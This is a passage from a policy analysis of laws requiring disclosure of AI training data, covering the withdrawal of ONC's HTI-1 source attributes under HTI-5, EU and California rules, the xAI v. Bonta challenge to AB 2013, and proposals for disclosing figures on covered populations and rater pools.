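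HTI-1 also applied only to tools supplied with certified software. An insurer's own tool, such as nH Predict, fell outside it.

### The withdrawal of HTI-1's requirements

In December 2025 ONC proposed abolishing the source attributes and much of the rest of the certification programme. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued that nobody had shown the information to be useful in clinical practice and that removing it fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

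ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still eliminated the source attributes, which Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, calls "AI model cards". According to the official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its publication on October 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, 2027.

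ONC argues that fewer requirements will leave software makers more time for their customers' needs and bring more competitors into the market, giving hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed several changes in the final rule but did not single out the source attributes.

There is little evidence that hospitals act on such documentation, which gives the complaint about clinical usefulness some force. But developers did not have to provide the attributes until the start of 2025, and by the end of that year ONC had proposed abolishing them. A proper study would have had to compare hospitals' purchases, or their patients' health, before and after the rule, so the lack of proof by December 2025 is weak evidence that the attributes would not have worked.

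The argument about cost is also hard to assess. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports projected savings of $1.5 billion, but that figure covers all of HTI-5, and many of the criteria the rule removes concern outdated technology.

Some of the savings on AI will also become costs elsewhere. Yesil (2026) argues in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that health systems will have to build their own ways of vetting clinical AI. Suppose a developer needs 200 hours to describe a tool's training data, and 500 hospitals buy the tool. If each hospital spends 20 hours trying to find the same information, together they will spend 10,000 hours, and they may still fail because the developer has the records.

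Large teaching hospitals can afford such work, and their size gives them the bargaining power to demand answers in a contract. Small rural hospitals usually lack both the money and the bargaining power, and their patients are more likely to differ from those in the training data. Removing the requirement is therefore likely to do the most harm at small rural hospitals, where the information is most useful.

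### What each law requires

The table compares the four sets of duties. The last row describes HTI-1 before its withdrawal.

| Rule | Must the developer name the source institution? | Must it describe the covered population? | Must it describe the rater pool? | Who gets the information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 10 | It must deal with the data's origin | It must check that the data are representative | No, though it must manage labelling | Regulators and, in part, buyers |
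| EU, Article 53 | In part: large public datasets and main websites | Only in broad terms | No | The public |
| California, AB 2013 | "Sources or owners", in summary | No | No, only the types of labels | The public |
| US, HTI-1 | Not necessarily by name | Yes | No | Users of the software |

The two rules that seriously address which people the data represents apply to medicine and other high-risk uses, and neither gives the public a right to see that information. The two that require publication cover the models behind chatbots, but they mostly concern where material came from and who owns it. This arrangement is useful to copyright holders, who need to know whether a company copied their work, but much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's raters included anyone like her.

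### Secrecy, speech and the people in the data

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to some of these duties than to others. Popular AI reports that xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That could well be true of an unusual archive, but trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the age, sex and country of the people in the data, just as it is when disclosure is voluntary. California thus requires companies to disclose the more sensitive information, about their sources, but not these demographic facts, which they could publish with less risk.

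These laws probably require disclosure of sources rather than demographics because copyright holders lobbied for them and regarded sources as the main issue. The case law on compelled speech now gives legislators another reason to avoid demographics. xAI argued that AB 2013 was really an attempt to root out bias in training data, and Bernal rejected this partly because the law doesn't require companies to disclose anything about bias. A law that required figures on race or politics would be easier to portray as an attempt to influence models' output.

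Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgements. For example, a law could require a count of raters by country rather than a statement on whether the pool was biased, which a company might dispute. Courts could still reject a factual requirement, because they have lately taken a broad view of what is controversial. The Ninth Circuit has struck down warnings about possible cancer risks from glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists would not normally dispute the number of raters in each country, so a requirement to disclose it should be easier to defend.

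Supporters of AB 2013 emphasize how outsiders could use better information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), an appeals court brief from a free-speech organization, argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about how AI systems are built, and that transparency laws can weaken that control. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group, argues that researchers and courts can't easily judge whether a system is fair or safe without basic facts about its data. Both arguments support disclosure in general more strongly than they support the current summaries, which leave out most of what a researcher would need to study fairness.

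Disclosing more to fewer people could avoid part of the conflict. Under HTI-1, clinicians who used a tool received details about it, but the developer did not have to publish them, which reduced the risk to trade secrets. Neither patients nor researchers outside the hospital had a right to see the information. A law could combine public and restricted disclosure by requiring developers to publish totals for the covered population and the rater pool, and to share the names of suppliers and the instructions to raters only with regulators and buyers.

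House members from both parties have introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for the training data of high-impact models. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, developers would have to explain where their data come from, how they train their models and whether they collect data from users. The explanation of training could include the raters, but only if the Commission's rules required it.
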